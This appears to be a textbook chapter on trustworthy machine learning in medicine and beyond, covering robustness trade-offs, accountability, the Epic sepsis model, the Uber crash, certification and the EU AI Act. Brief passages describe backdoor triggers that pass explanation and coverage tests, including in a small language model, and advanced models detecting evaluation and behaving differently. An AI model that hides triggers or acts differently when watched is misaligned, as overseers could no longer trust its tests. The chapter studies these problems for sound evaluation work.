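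A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a fact, such as whether the model has already settled on option C. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of patterns without being told which facts to look for, and represents each activation as a sum of a few of these patterns. Researchers then try to work out what each pattern stands for. In activation steering, they add or remove a pattern while the model runs and see how this affects the answer.

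Only the last of these directly tests a cause. A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, so it might find the portable machine's marker in the activations of a pneumonia model whose output doesn't depend on it. A researcher who names a sparse autoencoder's patterns by looking at a few examples may again be choosing by plausibility. If removing the marker's pattern changes the diagnosis, that is much better evidence that the model relies on the marker, provided the removal doesn't disturb other things the model was computing.

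These methods could reveal an influence that the written reasoning leaves out, such as a hint. But they need access to the model's internals, which the companies behind the leading language models generally don't give customers.

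## Conflicts between the properties

A method that improves one of these properties can damage another. Outlier exposure, for example, helps a model flag knee X-rays but can make it misread more chest X-rays from a new scanner. A hospital can work on the properties one at a time if such conflicts are rare or easy to fix, but otherwise it has to decide what to give up.

### Hard cases and wrong labels

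Two of the training methods described earlier treat high losses in opposite ways. Co-teaching drops training examples with high losses, on the assumption that their labels are wrong, whereas group DRO gives extra weight to groups with high losses because it assumes they have had too little influence on training.

At Hospital A, 10 of 1,000 patients are ill but lack the portable machine's marker, and 810 are healthy and lack it. If a software fault reverses 5% of all labels, the records will list about 50 patients without the marker as ill. About 40 of them are healthy and 10 are ill. A model that looks only at the marker gives all 50 the same prediction, so they have the same high loss. Co-teaching would tend to drop all 50, including the 10 or so who are correctly labelled. Group DRO would put the most weight on this group, in which four labels out of five are wrong. It is impossible to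 tell from the losses alone which method is right, but a radiologist could recheck the 50 X-rays in an afternoon.

### Accuracy on the wrong line

Wrong labels can also disrupt the pattern that Miller and colleagues found, in which models that do better on familiar data also do better on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned about 400 classifiers to recognise what a satellite photograph shows, such as a military facility. They simplified the task to five labels and added a spurious feature by making the region of the world match the label in 90% of the training images. The shifted test images came from WILDS, were taken later, and did not have this regional pairing added.

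When the training labels were correct, accuracy on familiar and shifted images rose together. When each label had a 50% chance of being corrupted, the pattern reversed among models that still fitted every training label, and those that did better on familiar images did worse on shifted ones. If early stopping, stronger regularisation or a narrower network kept models from memorising all the wrong labels, the two accuracies still rose together, though less closely. With label noise but no regional pairing, the two accuracies were almost unrelated, so the reversal required both faults.

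This can happen in a linear model with 300 features, only one of which carries information about the label. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the label from the sign of the total. It can fit a correct label using the informative feature. A wrong label contradicts that feature, so the model can fit it only by putting weight on the irrelevant features.

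Giving weight to irrelevant features does little harm on familiar data, because their effects mostly cancel out. Suppose a model gives 100 such features a weight of 0.05 each, and each has a standard deviation of 0.32. Together they typically move the total by about 0.16. But if a new setting shifts each feature by 0.25 in the direction that lowers the total, the total falls by 100 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 1.25. A total of 1 would stay positive under ordinary variation, but the shift would reduce it to −0.25 and change the prediction.

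Sanyal and colleagues prove that a shift of this kind reverses a positive prediction with a probability of at least $1-e^{-\Gamma}$, where

$$\Gamma = \frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}$$

Here k is the number of irrelevant features the model uses, and τ and M are the smallest and largest absolute values of their weights. The alignment γ measures how directly the average shift opposes those weights, σ is the shift's random spread, and C is the largest total for any positive prediction. The bound applies when C is at most kτγ.

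When some labels are wrong, more training data can lower accuracy on shifted data. At a noise rate of 20%, 300 training examples include about 60 wrong labels, and 600 include about 120. The larger sample helps the model learn the informative feature, so accuracy on familiar data rises. But the model also has more wrong labels to memorise and spreads weight over more irrelevant features, so accuracy on shifted data falls. In the simulations without label noise, more data raised accuracy on both familiar and shifted data. Early stopping helps because networks tend to memorise wrong labels last.

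The conditions in these experiments were harsh. In the linear simulation, the researchers chose each shift to oppose the weights of the model they had just trained. When they made the shift nearly unrelated to the weights, the two accuracies rose together again. A 50% noise rate is also far above the 0.15% to 10% that Northcutt and colleagues estimated for well-known datasets. In a similar experiment with coloured digits, the pattern reversed only at higher noise levels. A hospital with a few wrong labels in every hundred probably won't see a reversal, but it still has a reason to distrust a model that fits all its labels perfectly.

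### Resistance to attack and ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately perturbed inputs, usually lowers accuracy on ordinary ones. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a toy example in which this drop is unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals y 95% of the time. Many weak features are each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the sign of any one of them matches y only 51% of the time, but the sign of their average matches y 99.9% of the time.

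An attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 turns a mean of 0.03 into −0.03, and the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature keeps its sign, because the attack only moves it from 1 to 0.94.

No classifier can have the best of both. One with 99% accuracy makes mistakes on at most 1% of cases, so it is wrong on at most a fifth of the 5% of cases in which the strong feature misleads. On the rest of that 5%, it follows the weak features against the strong one. After an attack, the 95% of cases in which the strong feature is right look just like those misleading cases, so the classifier gets at most a fifth of them right, which is 19% of all cases. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p,

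$$\text{accuracy under attack} \le \frac{p}{1-p} \times \text{ordinary error rate}$$

A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without an attack. More data would not remove the conflict, because it comes from the distribution itself.

Real images may not be like this. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the classes in standard image datasets are separated, so a small perturbation does not turn an image of one class into an image of another. They proved that, with this separation, a classifier whose output changes slowly around each image can be both accurate and robust, and they attributed the observed loss to current training methods.

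But a good classifier may exist and still be impossible to learn from the available data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that, for any dataset size, there are tasks where a perfectly robust classifier exists but every learning algorithm averages less than 51% accuracy under attack. On these same tasks, a classifier that is perfectly accurate on ordinary inputs is easy to learn. This helps reconcile the two earlier results. In the toy example, no amount of data could remove the conflict, whereas on real images the obstacle may be too little data or an unsuitable method. The model may also be too simple, an explanation that *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) attributes to Nakkiran.

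*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the trade-off of robustness for 186 robust image classifiers published up to 2024, comparing nearly all of them with ordinarily trained models of the same or a similar design.

| Dataset and limit on the attacker | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy under attack | Average loss of ordinary accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit on total change | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 |
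| CIFAR-10, limit per pixel | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
| ImageNet, limit per pixel | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, limit per pixel | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |

The averages are approximate because about half of the comparisons were between models of similar rather than identical design. The loss in accuracy has shrunk over the years, and two robust models beat their ordinary counterparts by about 0.4 points each. On CIFAR-10 with the per-pixel limit, the model that came closest to the best ordinary accuracy was 4.3 points behind and combined a robust classifier with a non-robust one. According to *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026), training on additional unlabelled images also helps, but the trade-off is still hard to handle.

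For now, protecting a model against attack makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. A hospital whose images come straight from its own scanners might reasonably decide that this protection doesn't justify misreading several more X-rays in every hundred.

Adversarial training can also affect a model's use of spurious features. At Hospital A, small changes to pixels could hide a faint cloudy patch more easily than a crisp marker, so training against such changes might push the model to rely on the marker. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) found that perturbing the training data increased reliance on the spurious feature when it was strongly associated with the label and easier to learn than the genuine one. When the change to each pixel was limited, the perturbations reduced that reliance if the association was moderate or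 the genuine feature was easier to learn. The tests used only linear classifiers on synthetic data.

Robustness seems to help with explanation in one respect. Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of robust models highlight features that people also find important. This makes saliency maps based on these gradients more plausible, though not necessarily more faithful to the model.

### Incompatible demands for stability

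Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) offer a unifying explanation for such conflicts in the ICML position paper *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*. They treat each property as a requirement that a model's behaviour stay the same when something changes.

| Property | The model's behaviour should stay the same when |
|---|---|
| Robustness | The hospital or the population changes |
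| Fairness | A protected attribute, such as a patient's age, changes |
| Privacy | One person's record joins or leaves the training data |
| Explanation | An irrelevant part of the input changes (but it should respond predictably to relevant changes) |

A model can improve its accuracy on familiar data by using anything that predicts the label. If a developer applies a requirement to ignore some factor too broadly, the model can lose useful information. Removing every effect of age from a medical model, for instance, also removes age-related signs of disease. The proposed solution is a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, which lets the developer block some paths and keep others.

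The researchers simulated 6,000 patients at three hospitals and used a model to predict who would be readmitted within 30 days. They count age's effect on readmission through laboratory results as legitimate, but its direct effect and its effect through insurance type as unfair. The hospital affects readmission through its policies, and it also leaves an artifact in the data that does not affect readmission.

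One method enforced only fairness, by penalising differences between the average predictions for two age groups. This weakened the legitimate path as well as the unfair one. Accuracy fell, and the predictions depended more on the artifact. Adding noise to every feature for privacy also reduced accuracy, and an attacker could still infer patients' insurance type. A model that used only laboratory results and the hospital, the inputs chosen using the graph, was best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explanation. On a hospital left out of training, it did worse than a method that was given only part of the graph but was trained on more varied data.

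The simulation illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it, as the paper largely acknowledges. It used one invented graph, which the causal model was given in advance. The explanation score measured how far predictions depended on approved features, so a model built only from those features automatically scored a perfect 1. The causal model's lead in accuracy is also odd, because insurance type affects readmission in this simulation and the causal model did not use it. Its accuracy may have compensated for this because it was the only model given each patient's hospital directly.

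Outside a simulation, developers have to find the graph, and they often can't do so from data alone. Hospital A's records show that patients with the marker are more often ill. This could be because doctors use portable machines for the sickest patients, or because patients catch pneumonia in the intensive care unit where the machines are kept. The records could look the same either way. If patients are catching pneumonia in the unit, the marker would carry real information about risk, at least in hospitals with similar units. Binkyte and colleagues accept that a wrong graph can lead a developer to enforce the wrong demands, and that automated methods for finding graphs depend on assumptions and are sensitive to noise.

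They suggest that developers without a full graph can train on varied environments instead. Invariant risk minimisation and Group DRO attempt roughly this, but neither beat plain training on average in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison.

Even a correct graph would not settle every conflict. It can show that age affects readmission through insurance type, but people have to decide whether using that path is unfair. Some conflicts do not need a graph. The reversal that Sanyal and colleagues found comes partly from memorised errors, which a developer can reduce by checking labels or stopping training earlier. Graphs are most useful for making developers state which changes a model should ignore, and why.

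### Guarantees that fail separately

One property can also fail while another holds, even when there is no trade-off between them. Shakhovska and colleagues define a model's competence envelope as the operating conditions in which both its predictions and explanations meet a required standard. They tested the idea on 30,066 Telegram messages about war, using a simple linear classifier to predict which messages users would forward most.

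Prediction sets had to contain the true label at least 88% of the time, slightly below the 90% target. For explanations, a drift score compared the importance the model gave to each feature with a reference profile. A score of 0 means the two profiles match in their proportions, and the limit was 0.20.

| Stress | Coverage of prediction sets | Explanation drift |
|---|---|---|
| Time passes, from January to May | Falls from 93% to 82%: fails | Almost unaffected |
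| Training examples fall from 4,000 to 300 | Still 91% | Rises from 0.13 to 0.33: fails |
| Compression removes the smallest 70% of weights | Still 88% | Reaches 0.26: fails |

The failures over time and with scarce data appeared again on a dataset of 36,642 Reddit posts about climate. With heavier compression, at 85% of weights, coverage failed too. Combining scarce data with wrong labels increased prediction error by roughly the sum of their separate effects, although the researchers had also expected combined stresses to do more damage than that.

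These results show that a coverage test can miss a large change in what a model relies on. The explanations remained faithful throughout, because each feature's contribution can be calculated exactly for a linear classifier. With scarce data, the model itself changed, much as D'Amour and colleagues' retrained models differed despite similar scores. As expected, explanation drift hardly changed over time, since the model kept the weights it had learned in January.

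The explanation standard was less effective against a deliberate attack. The researchers planted a rare cue in the training messages. Adding that cue to other messages then made the model misclassify 88% of them, up from 28%. Coverage stayed at 90%, and measured accuracy rose from 73% to 89%. Explanation drift rose from 0.10 to 0.18, a useful warning sign, but stayed within the 0.20 limit, so the model would have passed both tests. In a similar attack on a small language model, checking explanations on clean inputs also failed to reveal the backdoor.

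### The lack of a joint benchmark

Few studies measure several properties of the same model, so nobody knows how common these conflicts are. In their review of the TrustNLP workshops on trustworthy language processing, Gupta and colleagues found that research on trade-offs became prominent only in 2024. One paper from that year studied adapters, small add-on modules that let a model be fine-tuned with fewer resources. Adapters kept accuracy close to that of full fine-tuning, but their effect on fairness varied between groups, and they sometimes worsened existing bias. Another paper found that making a model fairer did not reliably improve its explanations, and that improving its explanations did not reliably make it fairer.

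The review concludes that no single benchmark captures how the properties interact, and that existing frameworks list the properties without specifying the trade-offs between them. It covers only one workshop series, so it could have missed such a benchmark elsewhere. But Shakhovska and colleagues similarly complain that benchmarks for distribution shift test only one stress at a time. In the meantime, a hospital that retrains or compresses its pneumonia model to improve one property has to retest all the others.

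## Accountability once a system is in use

A hospital that must retest its model after every change needs someone whose job it is to do so, and someone else who will notice if it doesn't happen. Accountability means that an identified person or organisation has to answer to somebody for what a system does. For the pneumonia model, its parts might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Who answers | The head of radiology for how the hospital uses the model, the developer for how it built it |
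| To whom | The hospital's safety board, its patients and the regulator |
| For what | Missed pneumonia and false alarms among adult patients |
| With what evidence | Local test results, logs and incident reports |
| With what consequence | The board can restrict the model or switch it off |

Transparency provides some of the evidence needed for accountability, but it doesn't require anyone to act on it. A hospital could publish a model's error rates every month without giving anyone the authority to switch the model off.

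Accountability can exist without legal liability, which concerns who must pay damages or face punishment. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on a fatal crash involving an Uber test car, states that the agency does not assign blame and that US law keeps its reports out of damages suits. Uber still had to explain to investigators what its software and managers had done.

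Whether a hospital is accountable for how it uses a model doesn't depend on how good the model is. If it keeps no record of an excellent model's answers and a patient complains about a missed pneumonia, nobody can find out whether the model missed it or a radiologist overruled the model. A hospital that tests the marker model on its own patients, finds that it misses everyone with pneumonia, and sends it back before it harms anyone there is fully accountable, even though the model is bad.

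### Documents, logs and incident reports

People can judge whether a system has failed only if they know what it was for, so the developer and the hospital first need a statement of intended use. For the pneumonia model, the intended use might be to give radiologists a second opinion on chest X-rays of adults, taken on two named types of scanner. A model card adds test results for different groups of patients and lists known weaknesses. Dataset documentation records where the training examples came from, who labelled them and what definition the labellers used.

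*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers who openly document a system's weaknesses give useful material to competitors and to people who might sue, a risk that developers who say little avoid. Readers also can't verify a voluntary disclosure.

Once the model is running, a log should record the score, the threshold, the model version, the scanner and the radiologist's decision for every patient. Incident reports help staff find the causes of individual failures but are poor evidence of how common failures are. Five missed cases in a month would be better than expected among 100 patients with pneumonia and alarming among 20. Pan and colleagues decline to calculate failure rates from incident reports that don't record exposure, such as the number of miles driven or tasks attempted.

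### Monitoring when the true answer comes late

Drift is a gradual change in the data or in a model's performance after deployment. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* cites an analysis in which an algorithm's predictive value dropped significantly as the COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients.

Hospitals often learn the true diagnosis weeks later or never, so the model's output is the easiest thing to monitor. The pneumonia model normally flags about 180 of every 1,000 patients, and chance alone would usually keep the monthly count between 156 and 204. If pneumonia became twice as common, the model would flag 260 patients and trigger an alert, although its sensitivity and specificity had not changed. But if sensitivity fell from 90% to 70% while false positives rose from 90 to 110, the model would still flag 180 patients, and the monitor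 would not detect that missed cases had tripled from 10 to 30.

To find missed cases, someone has to recheck patients the model cleared. A random sample of 200 of the 820 cleared patients would contain two or three missed cases in a normal month and about seven after the fall in sensitivity. An alarm set at six missed cases would detect the change about three times in four, but would require 200 extra readings a month.

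The radiologist doing the rechecking should not see the model's answer first, or the new label may repeat it. Labels influenced by the model can distort monitoring even when labels seem plentiful. A later study of sepsis prediction, described below, counted a case only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. The study warns that the model's alerts could have prompted some of those orders and made the model look more accurate.

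### Replacing a scanner

Suppose the hospital buys a new type of X-ray scanner.

1. The new scanner is not in the statement of intended use, so the hospital's rules require a new validation. The head of radiology asks the developer for any results on that scanner.
2. The model runs silently. It scores every X-ray, but radiologists read the images without seeing the scores. At 50 X-rays a day, this takes 20 days to cover 1,000 patients, about 100 of them ill.
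3. The model catches 80 of the 100 ill patients and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 healthy ones. The hospital had set a minimum sensitivity of 85% beforehand, so the model stays off.
4. Scores seem to run lower on the new images, so the hospital lowers the threshold. It tests the new threshold on another 1,000 patients, because a threshold usually looks better on the patients used to choose it.
5. If the model passes, the safety board records who approved its return, with which version and threshold, and updates the intended use.
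6. The board also sets a rule for withdrawal, such as six missed cases in a monthly sample. It names someone on every shift who can switch the model off without asking permission.

With only 100 ill patients, the 95% interval around a sensitivity of 80% runs from about 72% to 88%, so the hospital can't be sure that the model was below the minimum in step 3. It has to decide in advance whether to require evidence that the model meets the minimum or evidence that it doesn't. For a new scanner, it should require evidence that the model meets the minimum.

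### The Epic sepsis model

Many US hospitals used a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, without validating it locally. Its developer, Epic Systems, also makes the electronic records used by more than half of US hospitals and health systems. The model calculated a risk score for every patient every 15 minutes. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but a team at the university measured 0.63.

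The team's 2021 study covered 38,455 hospitalisations at its own medical centre, and patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations. Only 843 of these (12%) involved sepsis, and the model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. It flagged only 183 sepsis cases in which the patient had not received antibiotics in time.

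Much of the gap came from the labels. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Testing a model this way counts predictions as successes even if the doctor already suspects sepsis when they arrive. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external studies of the model have found AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The lowest figure, slightly worse than guessing, came from an analysis that excluded predictions made after clinicians had recognised the illness.

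Epic disputed the Michigan findings. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company's reply that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to "cast a wide net", and had skipped the tuning hospitals should do before using the model. Epic also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed, and that customers had "complete transparency" into it.

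A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would then have missed even more than two thirds of the sepsis cases. Raising the threshold would not have changed the AUROC, which does not depend on it. If the model had to be tuned, every customer needed to test it locally, and no outside body checked whether they did. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* notes that the tool did not need review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and that no formal system monitored its performance across hospitals.

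The model's discrimination, meaning its ability to separate patients with the outcome from those without it, failed on patients and labels other than the developer's. The missing organisational check was independent validation before hospitals relied on the model.

Epic released a second version in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022) reports that Epic began work on it in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, so the criticism can't have been the only reason for the change. The new version uses a more standard definition of sepsis, and STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that Epic now recommends training it on each hospital's own data.

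Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model's second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had tuned it to its own patients. For comparison, the researchers set each site's threshold to catch 60% of cases.

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold (0–100) | Alerted patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded |
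|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. Local validation is still necessary, because a hospital like Michigan's would catch fewer than 60% of cases if it used Emory's threshold of 37. The last column counts patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. Epic advises against using the score for these patients, so the researchers left them out. With them included, the model would have caught only about 42% of Michigan's cases at that threshold.

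Ninety-five healthcare organisations were using the new version by August 2025, while more than 100 still used the original. Four years after the Michigan study, neither the developer nor a regulator had made those organisations stop using it.

### Recalls of medical AI

Devices that the FDA authorises are better documented, because it publishes recalls. Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI devices to recall records in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) and found 182 recalls, involving 60 of the devices. Of those recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. That route doesn't require testing on patients in advance. The most common cause of recall was an error in diagnosis or measurement. After adjustment for manufacturer, year and specialty, devices without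 reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a weaker link between clinical studies and recalls. Among 903 devices, manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After accounting for other differences, the researchers estimated a typical device's risk of recall within a year at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, but the uncertainty around both figures was far larger than the gap. Part of the raw difference may reflect hardware, since devices that combined software with equipment had a recall rate of 12.1%, against 2.1% for software alone.

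Reports of problems with how people used a device were a stronger warning sign. Manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with such reports, though the estimate is again imprecise. This supports monitoring for uses outside the stated purpose as well as for model errors.

Both studies can count only faults that somebody found and reported. Ren and colleagues searched two safety databases and found no reports for 826 of their 903 devices. Most of those devices may work well, but there would also be no reports if nobody was checking them for faults.

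### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed what the software did:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
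| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, and with them the evidence that she was moving across the road. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk.

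The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might make the car brake violently for no reason. After the delay, the car was designed to brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not just reduce its severity. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

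The model failed to recognise a situation outside its assumptions or handle its own uncertainty. Its labels for what was ahead kept changing for over four seconds, a sign that they were unreliable, and a more cautious design could have slowed the car for that reason alone. Uber later told investigators that revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019).

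Uber's managers had reason to expect pedestrians to cross away from crosswalks. The company's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators regularly met such pedestrians and were trained for them. But the self-driving division had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. To avoid radar interference, it had switched off the automatic emergency braking that Volvo built into the car, without fully replacing it. A few months before the crash, it had also cut the crew in each car from two people to one.

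The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The agency listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, among the contributing factors. Of the organisational checks, supervision of the operator failed most plainly. A camera recorded her on every trip, but investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed her footage.

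Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash, and Arizona suspended the company's permission to test there a week later. When Uber resumed testing in December, it used two operators, monitored their attention in real time and left Volvo's braking system on.

### Human oversight as a safeguard

Uber's safety case relied on a human operator to notice what the software missed. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It attributed the actual operator's long distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it usually works. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

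Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's answer over one's own judgement. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study made fewer correct decisions when they saw a model's wrong predictions than when they worked alone, so having a qualified person review a model's output is not enough to prevent errors.

Frequent false alerts also give staff good reason to pay less attention to later ones. Even with the second version of the Epic model, staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

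Oversight can fail, so it works better when the organisation tests it. A hospital could mix X-rays that the model is known to misread into radiologists' normal workload and measure how often they catch the errors. Uber could have run a similar test with its videos of operators, but it usually reviewed them only after someone reported a possible violation. Those reviews caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, so managers had evidence before the crash that the safeguard was unreliable.

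AI agents may act faster than anyone can follow, so Pan and colleagues recommend limits that don't depend on someone watching. They would specify an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, give it no more authority than an untrusted account, and block forbidden actions with separate software that the agent can't override.

### Independent certification

If developers and users can't be relied on to check themselves, an outside body could check them. Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose independent certification based on what a system does for people once it is in use, rather than on the developer's internal procedures. They compare today's market to the used-car market, where buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones won't pay extra for quality. They reviewed ten existing instruments, including laws, technical standards and benchmarks, and found that none required evidence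 that a system benefits the people it serves. Under their proposal, a basic certificate would rely on evidence that many developers already have, and higher tiers would require proof of good outcomes.

The cases above give some support for outside checks. The NTSB judged the voluntary safety self-assessments of the time inadequate and recommended that they be mandatory and evaluated by a federal agency. Epic's first sepsis model performed far worse at Michigan than Epic's figures had indicated. For the second version, Epic's figures were 0.83 to 0.86, close to the 0.82 to 0.92 that Wong and colleagues measured. A developer's own tests can be accurate, but customers could not tell which version's figures to believe until someone else repeated the tests.

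Measuring outcomes is harder. Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer doubts about feasibility by noting that leading developers already have evaluations, monitoring logs and incident records. But much of that evidence is about procedures and model outputs, and they consider such evidence insufficient. Showing benefit would require comparing patients treated with and without the system. Wong and colleagues could not determine, even with a large study, whether the sepsis model saved lives.

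A single certificate would also hide differences between sites. The second Epic model detected sepsis much more easily at MetroHealth than at Michigan, so a hospital would still have to run its own tests. Two risks acknowledged in the proposal are that certifiers can become too close to the industry and that buyers may care more about price. The hope is that insurers, investors and purchasing departments will demand certificates, as many companies now demand security audits from their suppliers. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 that sets up a pilot programme for independent verification organisations, and the pilot may provide the first real evidence.

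Certifiers would often have to work without access to a model's internals, but they could still find some problems. The Michigan team used only the Epic model's scores and the patients' records to show that the model performed poorly. But tests of outputs can't rule out a hidden trigger like the one in Shakhovska and colleagues' proof. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that advanced models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

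A vendor can also change a closed model without telling its customers, and the old test results may no longer apply. A hospital's contract can require the vendor to provide a fixed version and give advance notice of changes. The hospital can also run the same 200 stored X-rays through the model every week and investigate if any score changes.

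## What the law requires of high-stakes systems

In the European Union, a hospital won't have to negotiate all such terms itself. The AI Act, an EU regulation published in July 2024, turns several ideas from the 2019 ethics guidelines into legal duties. Most of these duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

### Which systems count as high-risk

The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended Act. However, a system's classification depends on its purpose and doesn't require anyone to estimate either quantity. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

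A system can be classified as high-risk in more than one way, including by falling under Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. A provider can avoid the classification if its system poses no significant risk, but it must document that assessment and register the system in an EU database.

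The other route is for products that EU safety law already regulates. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* sets out two conditions. The AI must be such a product or a safety component of one, and the product must need a conformity assessment by an outside body. The pneumonia model meets both, because EU law treats diagnostic software as a medical device and normally requires an outside body to assess it. Most of the Act does not apply directly to cars, aircraft or, since July 2026, machinery. Lawmakers intend to write matching requirements into the laws for each of these kinds of product.

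Most of the duties fall on the provider, here the company that develops and sells the pneumonia model. The hospital is the deployer, but if it substantially modifies the model, it becomes the provider and takes on those duties. Retraining the model on local patients' data could count as a substantial modification, unless the original provider planned for it in the first conformity assessment. This would matter for a product like the second Epic sepsis model, which Epic recommends training on each hospital's own data.

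### The duties and their closest technical measures

Article 9 of the Act, in the Commission's online edition, requires providers of high-risk systems to run a risk management process for as long as each system exists. They must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them as far as technically feasible, and test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. The remaining risk must then be judged acceptable, but the article gives no measure of acceptability.

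The Act's more specific duties cover data (Article 10), documentation (Article 11), logs (Article 12), instructions for deployers (Article 13), human oversight (Article 14), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). Article 72 covers monitoring after sale, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation.

| Article | Duty | Closest technical measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10: data | Use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors | Rechecking labels; comparing the data with the intended patients | No acceptable error rate and no method for finding errors |
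| 11: documentation | Show in writing that the system meets the requirements | Model cards and dataset documentation | Shows what the provider tested, not whether someone else would get the same result |
| 12: logs | Build the system so that it records relevant events automatically | Logging scores, thresholds and versions | Lists specific events only for remote biometric identification |
| 13: instructions | State the purpose, expected accuracy and known limits | Results by group and site; stress tests | No required metric |
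| 14: oversight | Enable people to understand, override and stop the system | Prediction sets, abstention and explanations | No test of whether people catch errors |
| 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an "appropriate level" of each | Shifted test sets, detectors for unfamiliar inputs, adversarial training | No minimum level and no list of shifts to test |
| 72: monitoring | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life | Drift monitoring; rechecking a sample of cases | No sample size or alarm level |
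| 86: explanation | Explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision | Readable models and counterfactuals | No test of faithfulness; leaves out the pneumonia model |

### No minimum accuracy and no mention of calibration

None of these articles sets a numerical threshold for accuracy, robustness or data quality. Their most concrete numerical requirement is that two people separately confirm a match by a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. This rule has exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

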